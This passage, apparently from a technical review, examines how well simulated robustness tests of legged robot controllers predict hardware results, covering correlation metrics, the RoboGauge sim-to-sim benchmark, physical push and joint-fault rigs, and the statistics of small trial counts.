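Here r is 0.98. The only ranking error is between A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.05, so MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.025. The mean bias error is 20 percentage points, even though r and MMRV both look excellent. For A, the simulated score predicts one fall in 20 runs, when the real rate is six in 20.

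If the simulation had instead swapped the scores of A and D, MMRV would be 0.375. An older measure, the Spearman correlation, compares only the ranks. It gives 0.8 for the swap of A and B, and would still give 0.8 if their real scores were 40 points apart. MMRV accounts for the size of the gap because small ranking errors often come from noise in the real trials.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation (r) can be unstable when the controllers have similar real success rates. Pooling results across tasks can also inflate it. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, calculates r over 16 combinations of method and task. This gives a steadier estimate, but r can be high merely because the same tasks are hard in simulation and on hardware.

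### Ranking controllers on the physical Ant

The closest hardware test of the Ant body comes from Lupu and colleagues, who built the small physical copy and a simulated version to match. They measured joint stiffness by pressing a leg onto a kitchen scale in steps of 0.1 radian, and floor friction by tilting a plate of the floor material. They also adjusted the simulation's contact settings until rapid, jerky commands no longer made the robot slide along the ground, an error that earlier controllers had exploited.

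They then trained 2,304 controllers in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, without domain randomization. The task was to walk back and forth across a circle 60 centimetres wide. From these they picked about ten whose simulated speeds were spread evenly between 13 and 23 centimetres per second, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. (The paper gives both ten and eleven for the number tested, and its supplement gives 6,912 for the number trained.)

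All the controllers walked in the right direction, which is a success for the simulation. But the fastest controller in simulation came sixth on the robot. Controllers next to each other in the simulated ranking differed by about 1 centimetre per second, so at least one of the five that beat it must have been roughly 5 centimetres per second slower in simulation. That gap is more than a fifth of the top speed, too large to explain the error as a confusion between controllers of nearly equal speed.

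Selection may explain part of this. Picking the top scorer out of 2,304 controllers favours those that walk well, but also those that benefit from remaining errors in the simulated physics. The physical Ant's power and data cable also complicated the hardware test, because less proficient controllers tangled it more often and nobody intervened when they did. Each controller had only one ten-minute run, so the test doesn't show how much speed varies between runs, and the order of controllers with similar speeds could easily change in a repeat test.

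Lupu and colleagues point out that improving a controller depends on comparing it with another, so an unreliable ranking makes it hard to find the best of a large simulated batch. Testing several candidates on the robot partly solves this problem. Running ten controllers for ten minutes each takes less than two hours, and in this case five were better than the one ranked first in simulation.

The experiment measured walking speed, not failures. Nobody pushed the robot or weakened its joints, and the designers chose a task in which it would rarely get stuck. The robot can keep walking after rolling onto its back if its knees have their full range of motion. The result is therefore not direct evidence of whether the torque errors that toppled the simulated Ant would topple a physical one. But even in ordinary walking, with a simulator fitted to the robot, the simulated ranking only roughly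 predicted the hardware results.

### Scoring a controller in a second simulator

A sim-to-sim test runs a controller in a different simulator from the one that trained it. Physics engines handle contact differently, so a controller that depends on a quirk of one engine will often do worse in another. The test costs little and puts no robot at risk, but it can't reveal errors that both simulators share, such as using the same wrong mass for a leg or leaving out motor heating.

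Wu and colleagues built a test of this kind, called RoboGauge, for the Unitree Go2. They trained controllers in the Isaac Gym simulator and scored them in MuJoCo:

1. **Quality.** Eight measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, cover the accuracy of speed and turning, motor power, joint limits, sideways tilt, smoothness of torque, balance and foot grip. The program combines them in a weighted geometric mean, so one very poor measure drags down the whole. It counts only the worse half of the results for each type of manoeuvre.
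2. **Difficulty.** Except on flat ground, each terrain has ten levels. A search finds the hardest level, L, at which the robot reaches its goal in more than 80% of runs.
3. **Combination.** The score for a terrain is S = 0.09(L − 1) + 0.19Q, where Q is the quality at that level.
4. **Averaging.** The final score is the average over seven terrains and nine friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0.

A controller that passes level 8 with a quality of 0.5 scores 0.63 + 0.095, or about 0.73. Passing one more level adds as much to the score as raising the quality by 0.47, so the score mainly reflects how difficult a terrain the robot can cross.

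To check the measures, Wu and colleagues used twelve motion-capture cameras to record a real Go2 as it walked forwards and sideways, turned, and walked over 10-centimetre stairs. They compared six of the measures from these recordings with the values from RoboGauge and from the training simulator. The table gives the average errors on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | RoboGauge error | Training simulator error |
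|---|---|---|
| Speed accuracy | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| Turning accuracy | 0.024 | 0.155 |
| Motor power | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Joint limits | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Sideways tilt | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| Torque smoothness | 0.018 | 0.058 |

RoboGauge was closer than the training simulator to the real robot's scores on five of the six measures. The largest difference was in turning accuracy on stairs, where the real robot scored 0.27, RoboGauge gave 0.25 and the training simulator gave 0.57. The exception was speed accuracy, where the training simulator's error was a quarter of RoboGauge's.

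The choice of controller also favours RoboGauge in this comparison. Wu and colleagues deliberately used one that had performed well in training and much worse on the robot, so the training simulator was bound to overestimate its performance on hardware. Repeating the measurements with a controller that transferred well would show whether the second simulator is more accurate in general or only better at exposing this kind of failure.

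### RoboGauge scores beside hardware survival

Wu and colleagues scored their own controller and three they had trained with earlier methods (CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ). They then tested all four and the Go2's built-in controller on the robot, using sudden sideways pulls of 80 to 100 newtons, smooth tiled stairs with 15.5-centimetre steps, and a 30-centimetre obstacle.

| Controller | RoboGauge score | Pulls survived | Stairs | Obstacle |
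|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' own | 0.671 | 18/20 | 85/85 | 17/20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11/20 | 18/85 | 0/20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8/20 | 24/85 | 0/20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7/20 | 12/85 | 0/20 |
| Built-in | not scored | 5/20 | 85/85 | 0/20 |

The simulated and real rankings of the four controllers agree completely for the pulls. A random ordering would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging, but the counts of 11, 8 and 7 are close enough that another 20 pulls per controller could reorder them. RoboGauge doesn't include pushes or pulls. The agreement suggests that controllers that cope with difficult terrain also tend to resist pulls, but the score doesn't predict the outcome of any particular pull.

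On the stairs, the ranking of CTS and HIM reverses. The 85 appears to count steps rather than separate attempts, since Wu and colleagues say their controller completed "the 85 steps". If so, a single slip may have decided each result, and the difference between 18 and 24 means little.

RoboGauge predicted both tests very well by the standard measures, with published figures of r = 0.99 and an MMRV of 0 for the pulls, and r = 0.93 and an MMRV of 0.035 for the stairs. But the scores for individual terrains show a serious error that these figures don't reflect. CTS scored 0.75 on simulated stairs in one direction and 0.62 in the other. Even with perfect quality, the formula gives those scores only at average levels above 7 and 5 respectively, and the steps at those levels are 20 and 18 centimetres high. On the robot, CTS failed most of the way along stairs with lower steps, and their friction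 coefficient of 0.38 was within the simulated range. This looks like a failure that the simulation missed, and a ranking can't show it because CTS was below the best controller both in simulation and on the robot.

Simulated scores predicted hardware results better in the obstacle test. The three weaker controllers averaged below level 7 (about 21 centimetres) on simulated obstacles, and none climbed the real 30-centimetre obstacle. Wu and colleagues' controller did well at the highest simulated levels, which go up to 28 centimetres, and usually climbed the real 30-centimetre one.

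Unitree's built-in controller survived the fewest pulls of the five but completed all the stairs, so no single overall score could rank it correctly in both tests.

Engineers would often want to use a simulated score such as RoboGauge's to choose between versions of one controller, but the hardware tests did not cover this use. Wu and colleagues trained each method three times and kept the version with the highest RoboGauge score. They report no hardware trials of the rejected versions, which might have performed just as well.

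### High correlations with wrong success rates

Research on robot arms has larger comparisons of scores, because an arm can repeat a task many times without falling over. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) built a simulated copy of a real workspace from a short video and compared three types of controller on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and placing fruit on a plate. The correlations between simulated and real success rates were 0.98 and 0.99, and MMRV was zero for both tasks, but in five of the six comparisons the simulated rate was 7 to 14 percentage points below the real one.

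With 15 trials per controller and task, each trial accounts for almost 7 points, so each of these gaps amounts to only one or two trials. The gaps all run in the same direction, so a real bias is likely, but there are too few trials to estimate its size precisely. The correlations are also based on only three controllers per task, so one weak controller and two strong ones are enough to produce a value near 1.

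Simulated scores can also be too high. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, used a neural network trained on video as the simulator. They tested controllers from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks and found strong correlations between simulated and real scores, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of the tasks. Engineers therefore have to measure the bias for each simulator and task instead of applying a standard correction to simulated success rates.

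*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real success rates for many versions of four controllers on three tasks: packing a plush toy into a box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. Correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.94, although the two rates differed noticeably for some controllers. Much of the agreement came from fitting the simulation to the real objects. Giving the toy a single stiffness, instead of fitting each part separately, lowered the correlation for toy packing from 0.94 to 0.69.

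The results of Zhang, Sha and colleagues also show why MMRV should be used with a second measure. For the rope task, a standard simulator had a correlation of only 0.24, compared with 0.71 for a version of their own simulator. Yet the standard simulator had the better MMRV, at 0.27 compared with 0.34. They explain that attempts at the task nearly always failed in the standard simulator, which left few differences to rank wrongly.

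### Why these measures say little about rare falls

A simulator can have a detection rate of zero for real falls with little effect on bias or r. Suppose a quadruped falls in 1% of real runs and its simulator predicts none of those falls. The simulated success rate is then 100% and the real one 99%, so the bias is one percentage point. If other controllers in the comparison do much worse, r will hardly change.

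Short hardware tests also tend to miss rare failures. If a physical Ant had a serious failure once an hour on average, a ten-minute run would have about an 85% chance of including no such failure. The score from that run would then measure speed accurately but would not reflect the risk of failure.

Correlation also depends on how different the controllers are. A high r is easier to get when they range from poor to excellent, as in the RoboGauge comparison. An engineer deciding whether a good controller is safe enough has a harder problem, because the remaining candidates may all survive 95 to 100% of ordinary runs, and the differences between them are then mostly noise.

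A failure search makes the mismatch worse because it looks for conditions that ordinary tests rarely include. For example, confirming on hardware that the G1 humanoid copes well with random disturbances would not show whether the attacks that defeated it in simulation also work on the physical robot.

### Checking verdicts one at a time

There is little direct evidence on whether simulated verdicts hold for physical quadrupeds. The ANYmal replay compared two conditions, and the simulated verdict matched the hardware result in both. Larger comparisons exist for robot arms and a self-driving car.

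Zhang, Sha and colleagues took recordings of real runs, set up the simulated objects in the same starting positions and replayed the same commands. Because they replayed both successes and failures, they could fill in all four cells of the comparison. Their counts give these reproduction and detection rates:

| Task | Runs | Simulated failures that were also real | Real failures that also occurred in simulation |
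|---|---|---|---|
| Toy packing | 300 | 132 of 157 (84%) | 132 of 169 (78%) |
| Rope threading | 405 | 77 of 101 (76%) | 77 of 105 (73%) |
| Block pushing | 192 | 111 of 128 (87%) | 111 of 112 (99%) |

Across the three tasks, there were 386 failures in simulation and 386 in reality, so the overall success rates were identical. But only 320 of the failures occurred in both. The simulator produced 66 failures that didn't occur in reality and missed 66 that did.

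These rates are high, but a quadruped would probably do worse in the same kind of test. An arm bolted to a table follows its commands fairly closely even if the simulated object slips a little. A walking robot has to keep correcting its balance, so recorded commands soon stop fitting its motion. Failures were also common in these tasks, at 26% to 58% of real runs, so the results may not carry over to rare failures.

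Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested verdicts in the other direction, from simulation to the real world. Their simulated car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, paused and then continued. A program generated 1,294 cases by varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused. About 2% of the cases were classed as unsafe because the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

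The team chose seven cases and ran each several times on a test track in California, using a real car and a dummy pulled by a motor. In simulation, two of the cases had been unsafe, three had been safe but close to unsafe ones, and two had been clearly safe.

| Simulated result | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%), including one collision |
| Safe but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
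| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

If the simulated verdicts were unrelated to the hardware results, a split this lopsided would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring, assuming independent runs. That assumption is generous, because all eight runs in the top row came from two cases.

Of the 15 track runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe (93.3%). Because nearly all cases pass in simulation, even this small failure rate could mean that simulation misses most of the dangerous ones. If the track results applied to all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the roughly 26 cases that were unsafe in simulation would be unsafe on the track. At a rate of one in 15, so would about 85 of the other 1,268. The simulation would then have caught only 16 of 101 dangerous cases, even though it caught five of the six unsafe runs on the track.

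The figure of 85 is almost certainly too high, because ten of the 15 runs used cases chosen for being close to failure. The other five runs, all of clearly safe cases, are too few to give a better estimate. To estimate the detection rate properly, the team would have needed a random sample of the simulated passes. Track testing was labor-intensive, with eight people spending half a day on setup and about 25 runs taking another half day.

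The track results also varied a lot between runs of the same case. In one case that was safe in simulation, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Part of the variation arose because an operator started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. But identical simulations also differed, because the driving software didn't behave exactly the same way each time. When results vary like this, it is better to compare how often a case fails in simulation and in reality than to give it a single "safe" or "unsafe" verdict.

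To separate errors in the simulator from errors in the experiment, Fremont and colleagues measured how the dummy moved in four of the track runs and simulated each run five times with those movements. The car's real and simulated paths still differed considerably more than the simulated paths differed from each other, so some of the gap was due to the simulator. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the model didn't properly represent the slight uphill slope. A tester could run the same check on a quadruped by measuring the push the robot received and putting it into the simulator.

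The causes of the unsafe runs suggest that the car was a relatively easy case for simulation. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six to planning software that kept switching between giving way and going ahead, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and one to a failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Indecisive planning can appear in any simulator that runs the same software and puts a pedestrian in roughly the right place. A quadruped's fall often depends on how a foot slips or how much torque a motor can deliver, so the simulator must also model those accurately.

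The distinction between finding software bugs and predicting physical behavior also matters for drones. In *Crashing Simulated Planes Is Cheap* (2018, listed in the robot software testing survey *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, 2026), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues asked whether simulation can detect robotics bugs early. A programming error such as a wrong sign or a missing check can cause a crash even in a crude simulator, because the simulated and physical robots run the same faulty code. A simulator that is good at finding such bugs may still be wrong about whether a 90-newton pull will knock over a Go2.

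## Applying pushes and joint faults to a physical robot

To check a simulation result about a 90-newton pull, a tester has to pull a real robot with 90 newtons of force. In a simulator, one line of code can apply a force of any size and direction to the trunk, starting and stopping at exact time steps. On hardware, an object has to touch the robot, and how hard and how long it pushes depends partly on how the robot moves. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem on ANYmal by adding only false orientation readings and commands in software. A tester can either imitate joint faults in software or build them into the leg.

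### Contact and timing

Suppose a swinging ball hits a robot that is free to slide. The robot's speed changes by

$$\Delta v = (1+e)\,\frac{m_b}{m_b+m_r}\,v$$

where m_b and m_r are the masses of ball and robot and v is the ball's speed. The bounce coefficient e is 0 if the two move on together and 1 if the ball rebounds without losing energy. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance*, swung a 6-kilogram ball at a 10.5-kilogram copy of MIT's Mini Cheetah quadruped. By this formula, a ball arriving at 4 metres per second would change the robot's speed by 1.5 metres per second with no bounce and 2.9 with a perfect one. A strip of padding can therefore matter as much as the height from which the tester releases the ball.

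The timing of a push also affects whether the robot stays up. Before the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues simulated 36,000 pushes, each an instant change in the trunk's speed, across three gaits and four moments in the stride. In a bounding gait, where the front and rear pairs of legs take turns on the ground, the robot could withstand a forward push of only about 2.5 metres per second while its rear legs were swinging, but about 6 metres per second slightly later, as they landed. A physical push of the right strength at the wrong moment may therefore produce the opposite result from the simulation.

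Chen and colleagues tested only sideways pushes on hardware. The simulated robot withstood pushes of 2 metres per second in every gait and at every moment tested, but the real one withstood at most 1.8 when trotting and 1.6 when bounding. Chen and colleagues mainly blame errors in the real robot's estimate of its own motion, because the simulation assumed this estimate was perfect. The real robot's legs also collided with each other and tracked their planned paths badly, and the simulation reproduced neither problem. The simulated robot was also 1.5 kilograms lighter.

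The simulation correctly predicted which of two controllers was better. On hardware, at about 1 metre per second, the robot fell in both gaits with the older controller but stayed up with the new one. During the tests, a shank broke once and a front leg came off the body twice.

### A repeatable impact

Most push tests are cruder than a swinging ball. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, list hand pushes, kicks, ropes, hockey sticks and yoga balls among the usual methods. They argue that test equipment should meet three requirements:

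- **Adaptive:** it works on many kinds of robot.
- **Repeatable:** nearly identical settings produce nearly identical impacts.
- **Fair:** the equipment and its settings alone determine the impact, whatever robot or controller is under test.

One proposed device for pushing robots is a pneumatic linear impactor, which uses compressed air to drive a 6.4-kilogram head along a straight line. Laboratories already used it to study car-crash injuries and hockey helmets. Between 1.5 and 4.4 metres per second, the air pressure predicted the head's speed to within 0.1 metres per second. Pendulums are simpler, and *Dysturbance* (2020) describes a pendulum rig, inspired by a machine for breaking metal samples, for testing legged robots. But a pendulum's speed depends on gravity and the height of its swing, so pendulums are harder to adapt to large or moving robots.

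Weng and colleagues struck a Digit humanoid from the front 36 times as it walked in place. They compared three controllers: one based on a simplified model of walking (13 impacts), one partly trained by reinforcement learning (9), and an older version of the manufacturer's controller (14). They raised the pressure gradually and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. Foam protected the robot's chest. A loose tether to an overhead rail kept the robot from hitting the floor, so they relied on an operator's judgment and the recorded motion to decide what counted as a fall.

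They describe each impact by the head's momentum, its mass times its speed, rather than by force. At 4 metres per second, the momentum is 25.6 kg·m/s. Stopping the head in 0.03 seconds takes an average force of about 850 newtons, and stopping it in 0.05 seconds takes about 510. The stopping time depends on the robot. The head slowed faster against the manufacturer's controller than against the model-based one, especially in hard impacts, so a test defined by force would have treated the two controllers differently.

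The head's incoming momentum is a fair description of what the machine does, but the head sometimes bounced back, which gave the robot more momentum than the head brought. If the head arrives at 4 metres per second and rebounds at 0.5, it transfers 28.8 kg·m/s, or 12% more. A simulation meant for comparison with these tests should therefore model a moving 6.4-kilogram head with its foam, rather than apply a fixed force to the trunk.

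### Why one "maximum push" is misleading

The model-based controller did best, withstanding an impact of 26.4 kg·m/s. That is close to the average effective momentum of an Olympic boxer's straight punch, which Weng and colleagues give as 26.5. Harder impacts did not always have worse outcomes. The manufacturer's controller fell after an impact at 3.89 metres per second but recovered from one at 4.23. The partly trained controller recovered at 3.214 metres per second but fell at 3.216, an almost identical speed.

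The speeds in the first pair differ by far less than the machine's error, so this is effectively the same test run twice with different results. The speeds in the second pair do differ, but one trial at each isn't enough to show that the harder impact was easier to survive. If a controller falls half the time at both speeds, it will survive only the harder impact in one out of four such pairs of trials.

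The strongest push survived is an unreliable measure of robustness. The manufacturer's controller survived the 4.23 impact, which had a momentum of 27.1 kg·m/s, so by that measure it would beat the controller that Weng and colleagues rank first. If it were scored by the weakest impact known to have toppled it, it would get no more than 24.9 kg·m/s. The percentage of impacts that cause a fall at each level of momentum is a fairer summary, but it requires several impacts per level.

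Step phase probably explains some of the scatter. Weng and colleagues recorded which foot was on the ground at each impact but did not control it, because they consider it unfair to hit a robot at one chosen phase. Leaving the phase uncontrolled suits a general rating, since accidental bumps come at any moment, but not a replay of a simulated failure that occurs in only one phase. For such a replay, the tester would have to trigger the impactor from the robot's footsteps, and the robot's drift would still disturb the timing. In these tests, the impactor's head hit the robot an average of 0.045 ± 0.034 seconds after reaching peak speed.

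Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper device, also with surprising results. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, they pulled a standing Digit with a rope attached to a hanging weight, which a microcontroller released after a set time. The pulls ranged from 79 to 214 newtons and lasted 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, with up to five trials each. In some sideways tests, a controller handled a larger pull better than a smaller one.

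A hanging weight only approximates the constant force used in a simulator. If the robot gives way, the weight accelerates downwards and the rope pulls less. For example, when the torso accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, a 214-newton weight pulls with only about 170 newtons. The test is therefore easier for a controller that lets the robot move with the pull than for one that resists it.

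The device still exposed a weakness in training. The simulated pushes were strong but very short, at 200 to 800 newtons for 0.02 seconds. Their impulse (force times duration) was at most 16 newton-seconds, about the same as the weakest pull in the hardware test, while the strongest pull reached 107. Informal trials had suggested that more varied pushes would not help. After the hardware test, van Marum and colleagues trained a new version with pushes of 20 to 200 newtons lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and it survived every pull, including an extra one of 258 newtons for half a second. They also changed how long each walking command lasted, but the longer pushes are the more likely cause of the improvement.

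### Later work on repeatability

Weng's group has since worked mainly on the statistics of testing. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, estimated how often pushes topple a simulated planar biped called Rabbit. They ran a standard sampling method 35 times on each of two controllers. Of the 1,225 pairs of results, one from each controller, 35 reversed the controllers' ranking, so two laboratories using this method could disagree about which controller was safer.

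To remedy this, they divide the range of possible risks into intervals and report the middle of the interval containing the estimate. Laboratories with slightly different estimates then usually report the same number. With this method, all 35 repetitions agreed for each controller, but the guarantee allowed an error of up to 20 percentage points, and each run took 10,939 simulated pushes, about 300 times the number of impacts in the whole Digit study.

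Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, applied a refined version to a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. They adapted a standard positioning test for industrial arms. The robot repeatedly returned its hand to one point, and nobody pushed it. Even with 700 movements per run, the average error varied noticeably between runs. With the new method, 196 of 200 runs gave the same result, using about 600 movements each.

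None of these studies tested a quadruped. The 2023 paper mentions quadrupeds as a possible extension. Weng is the technical contact for ASTM's proposed standard, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023). Chen and colleagues' pendulum is closer to what a quadruped tester needs, but its results come from one robot pushed from the side. According to *A Survey of Legged Robotics in Non-Inertial Environments* (2026), structured evaluation of legged robots, including repeatable physical tests, is only beginning to emerge.

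### Locking a joint

A joint fault should be easier to reproduce than a push because it doesn't depend on an outside object hitting the robot at the right moment. In *Saving the Limping* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied locked joints, which damaged gears can cause, on a Unitree A1. They point out that Okamoto and colleagues tested their fault-tolerant controller only on the simulated Ant, so its performance on a real robot was unknown.

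The simulated fault starts at a random moment and restricts one of the twelve joints to a narrow range around its current angle. The physical robot was tested with two versions of this fault. The "hardlock" is a 3D-printed bracket with a rod that joins the thigh to the calf. It fits only the calf joints, and someone has to attach it before the run. The "softlock" is a program that limits the target angle before it reaches the PD loop, and it works on any joint at any time.

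The rod and the softlock put different loads on the leg. Suppose the PD gain is 20 newton-metres per radian and the controller requests an angle 0.5 radians beyond the lock. The motor pushes against the rod with 10 newton-metres, but the softlock limits the request to the locked angle, so the motor does almost nothing. An outside load of 8 newton-metres hardly moves the rod but pushes the software-locked joint 0.4 radians out of position. Liu and colleagues did observe lower torques with the softlock, and the joint sometimes moved beyond its permitted range.

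The table gives their hardware results as average survival times, with a maximum of 20 seconds per run.

| Controller | Hip, softlock | Thigh, softlock | Calf, softlock | Calf, hardlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with locked joints | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Trained without faults | 20 s | 4 s | 1 s | 7 s |
| Built-in | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 s |

The controller trained without faults did much worse when software locked the calf than when a rod did. The different loads may explain this, but so may the timing. The softlock began during walking, while the rod was in place from the start, so a test with the rod leaves out the sudden change. Liu and colleagues give no trial counts, so chance could also account for part of the difference.

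The simulation did correctly predict which joints were most vulnerable to locking. Among the simulated robots that fell soonest, the controller trained without faults failed most often with a locked calf, and the calf was also its weakest joint on hardware. Locked hips caused little trouble in either setting. This is some evidence that failures from a simulated joint fault can carry over to hardware when the simulator models the actual robot.

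### Surviving by sliding

A simulated robot can also survive a joint fault in a way that would hardly work on a physical one. In *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots*, Hou, Tu and colleagues (2024) worked with SOLO8, a small quadruped that, like Ant, has two joints per leg. In simulation, they locked both joints of one leg or cut their power, and counted a run as a success if the robot didn't fall within eight seconds.

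Two comparison controllers, one trained only on a healthy robot and one trained on all conditions at once, survived some of the runs with a locked leg. Videos showed the first repeatedly putting the locked leg on the ground and sliding it quickly along the floor, while the second used a similar scraping gait. Hou and colleagues judged that these gaits would be impractical on a real robot.

Their measurements fit that description. At medium speed, the locked foot touched the floor for 5.8 with the healthy-trained controller, 7.4 with the one trained on everything, and 4.8 with their own, which sways the body to take weight off the leg. The paper's table gives no unit for these times, but seconds would fit an eight-second run. If so, the controller trained on everything dragged or rested its locked foot on the floor for more than 90% of the run.

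A sliding foot that carries a quarter of the robot's weight pulls the robot backwards with a force equal to 15% of its weight at a friction coefficient of 0.6, and 38% at 1.5. These coefficients are the two ends of the range used in training. The force acts at one corner of the body, so it also turns the robot. A simulated floor is perfectly even, but on a real floor a foot can catch on a joint between tiles, or stick and then jump forward.

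This robustness is false because, like the foot-jittering Ants of Lupu and colleagues, the robot succeeds in simulation with a gait that would probably not work on hardware. Neither the survival rate alone nor a search for failures would detect the problem, because the robot doesn't fall. Measuring how far each foot slides would detect it. Hou and colleagues report no hardware run of the sliding gaits, so the claim that these gaits would fail on hardware is expert judgement rather than observation. When Hou's team tested their own controller on the physical SOLO8, they imitated locked joints with higher PD gains, which stiffen a joint but do not stop it from moving.

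### Reproducing the Ant's torque errors

The attack on Ant multiplies each joint's torque by a constant. On a robot that accepts torque commands, a tester can do the same with one line of motor software. On a position-controlled robot, the tester has to scale the output of the PD loop, or equivalently both gains and any extra torque the controller adds, which requires access to that level of the software. Liu and colleagues couldn't apply even their softlock to the A1's built-in controller, because its interface accepts only high-level commands.

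In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), Gravina, Rossini and colleagues represent a weak motor by multiplying its PD output by an efficiency between 0 and 1, both in training and on the physical robot, a 68-kilogram quadruped called Kyon. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) instead lowers the maximum torque that a motor can produce in a simulated Unitree Go1. A robot with this lower limit may stand and walk normally and fail only when it needs full strength to recover.

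Weakening a real motor can produce either kind of fault, depending on how the tester does it. The example below applies each fault as a 25% reduction to the 48-volt motor from the earlier calculation of torque limits. The columns give the torque delivered when the controller requests 8 newton-metres from a motionless joint and when it requests 12 newton-metres from a motor turning at 40 radians per second.

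| Fault | Motionless, 8 N·m requested | Turning, 12 N·m requested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Software scales every torque | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Software lowers the torque limit | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Lower supply voltage | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Weaker magnets | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Lowering the voltage, the easiest way to weaken a motor, doesn't reproduce the Ant's fault. The motor still delivers modest torques in full at low speed but loses far more than 25% of its torque at high speed. Weakening the magnets with heat reproduces the fault, because the motor's electronics keep supplying the current that a healthy motor would need. Scaling the torque in software has the same effect, is much cheaper, and can be undone afterwards.

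Software is also the only practical way to reproduce the attack's most harmful pattern, which made six of Ant's joints much too strong. A wrong torque constant in a motor's electronics can make a real joint too strong, and scaling the command reproduces that error exactly if the motor can supply the extra torque. Software scaling doesn't reproduce the other effects of a real breakdown, such as drag or play in a damaged gearbox.

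Recent hardware tests have concentrated on joints that lose power. *FT-WBC* used a Go2 with an arm on its back. In simulation, the robot stayed up in 92% of runs on average when one joint had a tenth of its normal strength, and in 81% when the joint had none. Survival was lowest, at 67% to 69%, when a calf joint lost all its strength. The same controller then ran on the physical robot without further training, and the study shows the robot regaining its gait after a rear calf joint lost power. Gravina and colleagues cut the power to one of Kyon's joints while the robot walked on flat ground.

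These tests used controllers trained for the fault, and they weakened joints, whereas the Ant's worst pattern made joints stronger. Combinations of faults have received more attention recently. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) weakens up to eight joints of a Go2 at once, but measures the effect by reward rather than by falls.

The robot's size also limits how far a result carries over. Hou and colleagues' SOLO8 learned to hop on three legs when the fourth was unpowered. Gravina and colleagues point out that such vigorous recoveries are less feasible for heavier quadrupeds, which have less torque to spare and can't step as quickly. A small robot's success with a dead joint is therefore weak evidence that a 68-kilogram robot would also succeed.

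## How many physical trials a robustness claim needs

One fall on hardware can prove that a robot has a weakness, but showing that it rarely falls can take hundreds of trials. Simulation can reduce the number of physical trials needed to estimate an average score, but it helps much less in showing that falls are rare.

### Whether a robot can fall and how often it does

If a tester replays a simulated failure and the physical robot falls, the weakness exists unless the robot would have fallen anyway. If the robot falls in 5% of undisturbed walks, one fall could be a coincidence, but the chance of three coincidental falls in three replays is only 1 in 8,000.

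The replay doesn't reveal how often the robot will fall in use, because the search picked that condition for causing falls. The overall rate is

$$P(\text{fall}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{fall}\mid c)$$

where c stands for each condition the robot may meet. Replays estimate the second factor for one condition, and the first has to come from records of where the robot works. Suppose a robot falls in nine of ten replays of a certain push, and such a push occurs once in 10,000 walks. That weakness would then cause about 0.9 falls per 10,000 walks.

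An adversarial search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate. If it runs 10,000 simulations without toppling the robot, they don't count as 10,000 random trials, because the program selected each condition based on earlier results. They show only that the search found no failures within its limits and budget.

Calling a simulated failure spurious also takes repeated physical trials. If the physical robot falls in 30% of replays, five replays still have a 17% chance of showing no falls. Nine replays without a fall rule out a fall rate of 30% or more with 95% confidence.

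### What 20 trials can show

In the sideways-pull test by Wu and colleagues, the Go2 survived 18 of 20 pulls with their own controller and 11 of 20 with CTS. The observed survival rates are 90% and 55%, but the true rates could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

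Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20, and from 34% to 74% for 11 out of 20. So even the better controller might fail to withstand 30% of such pulls.

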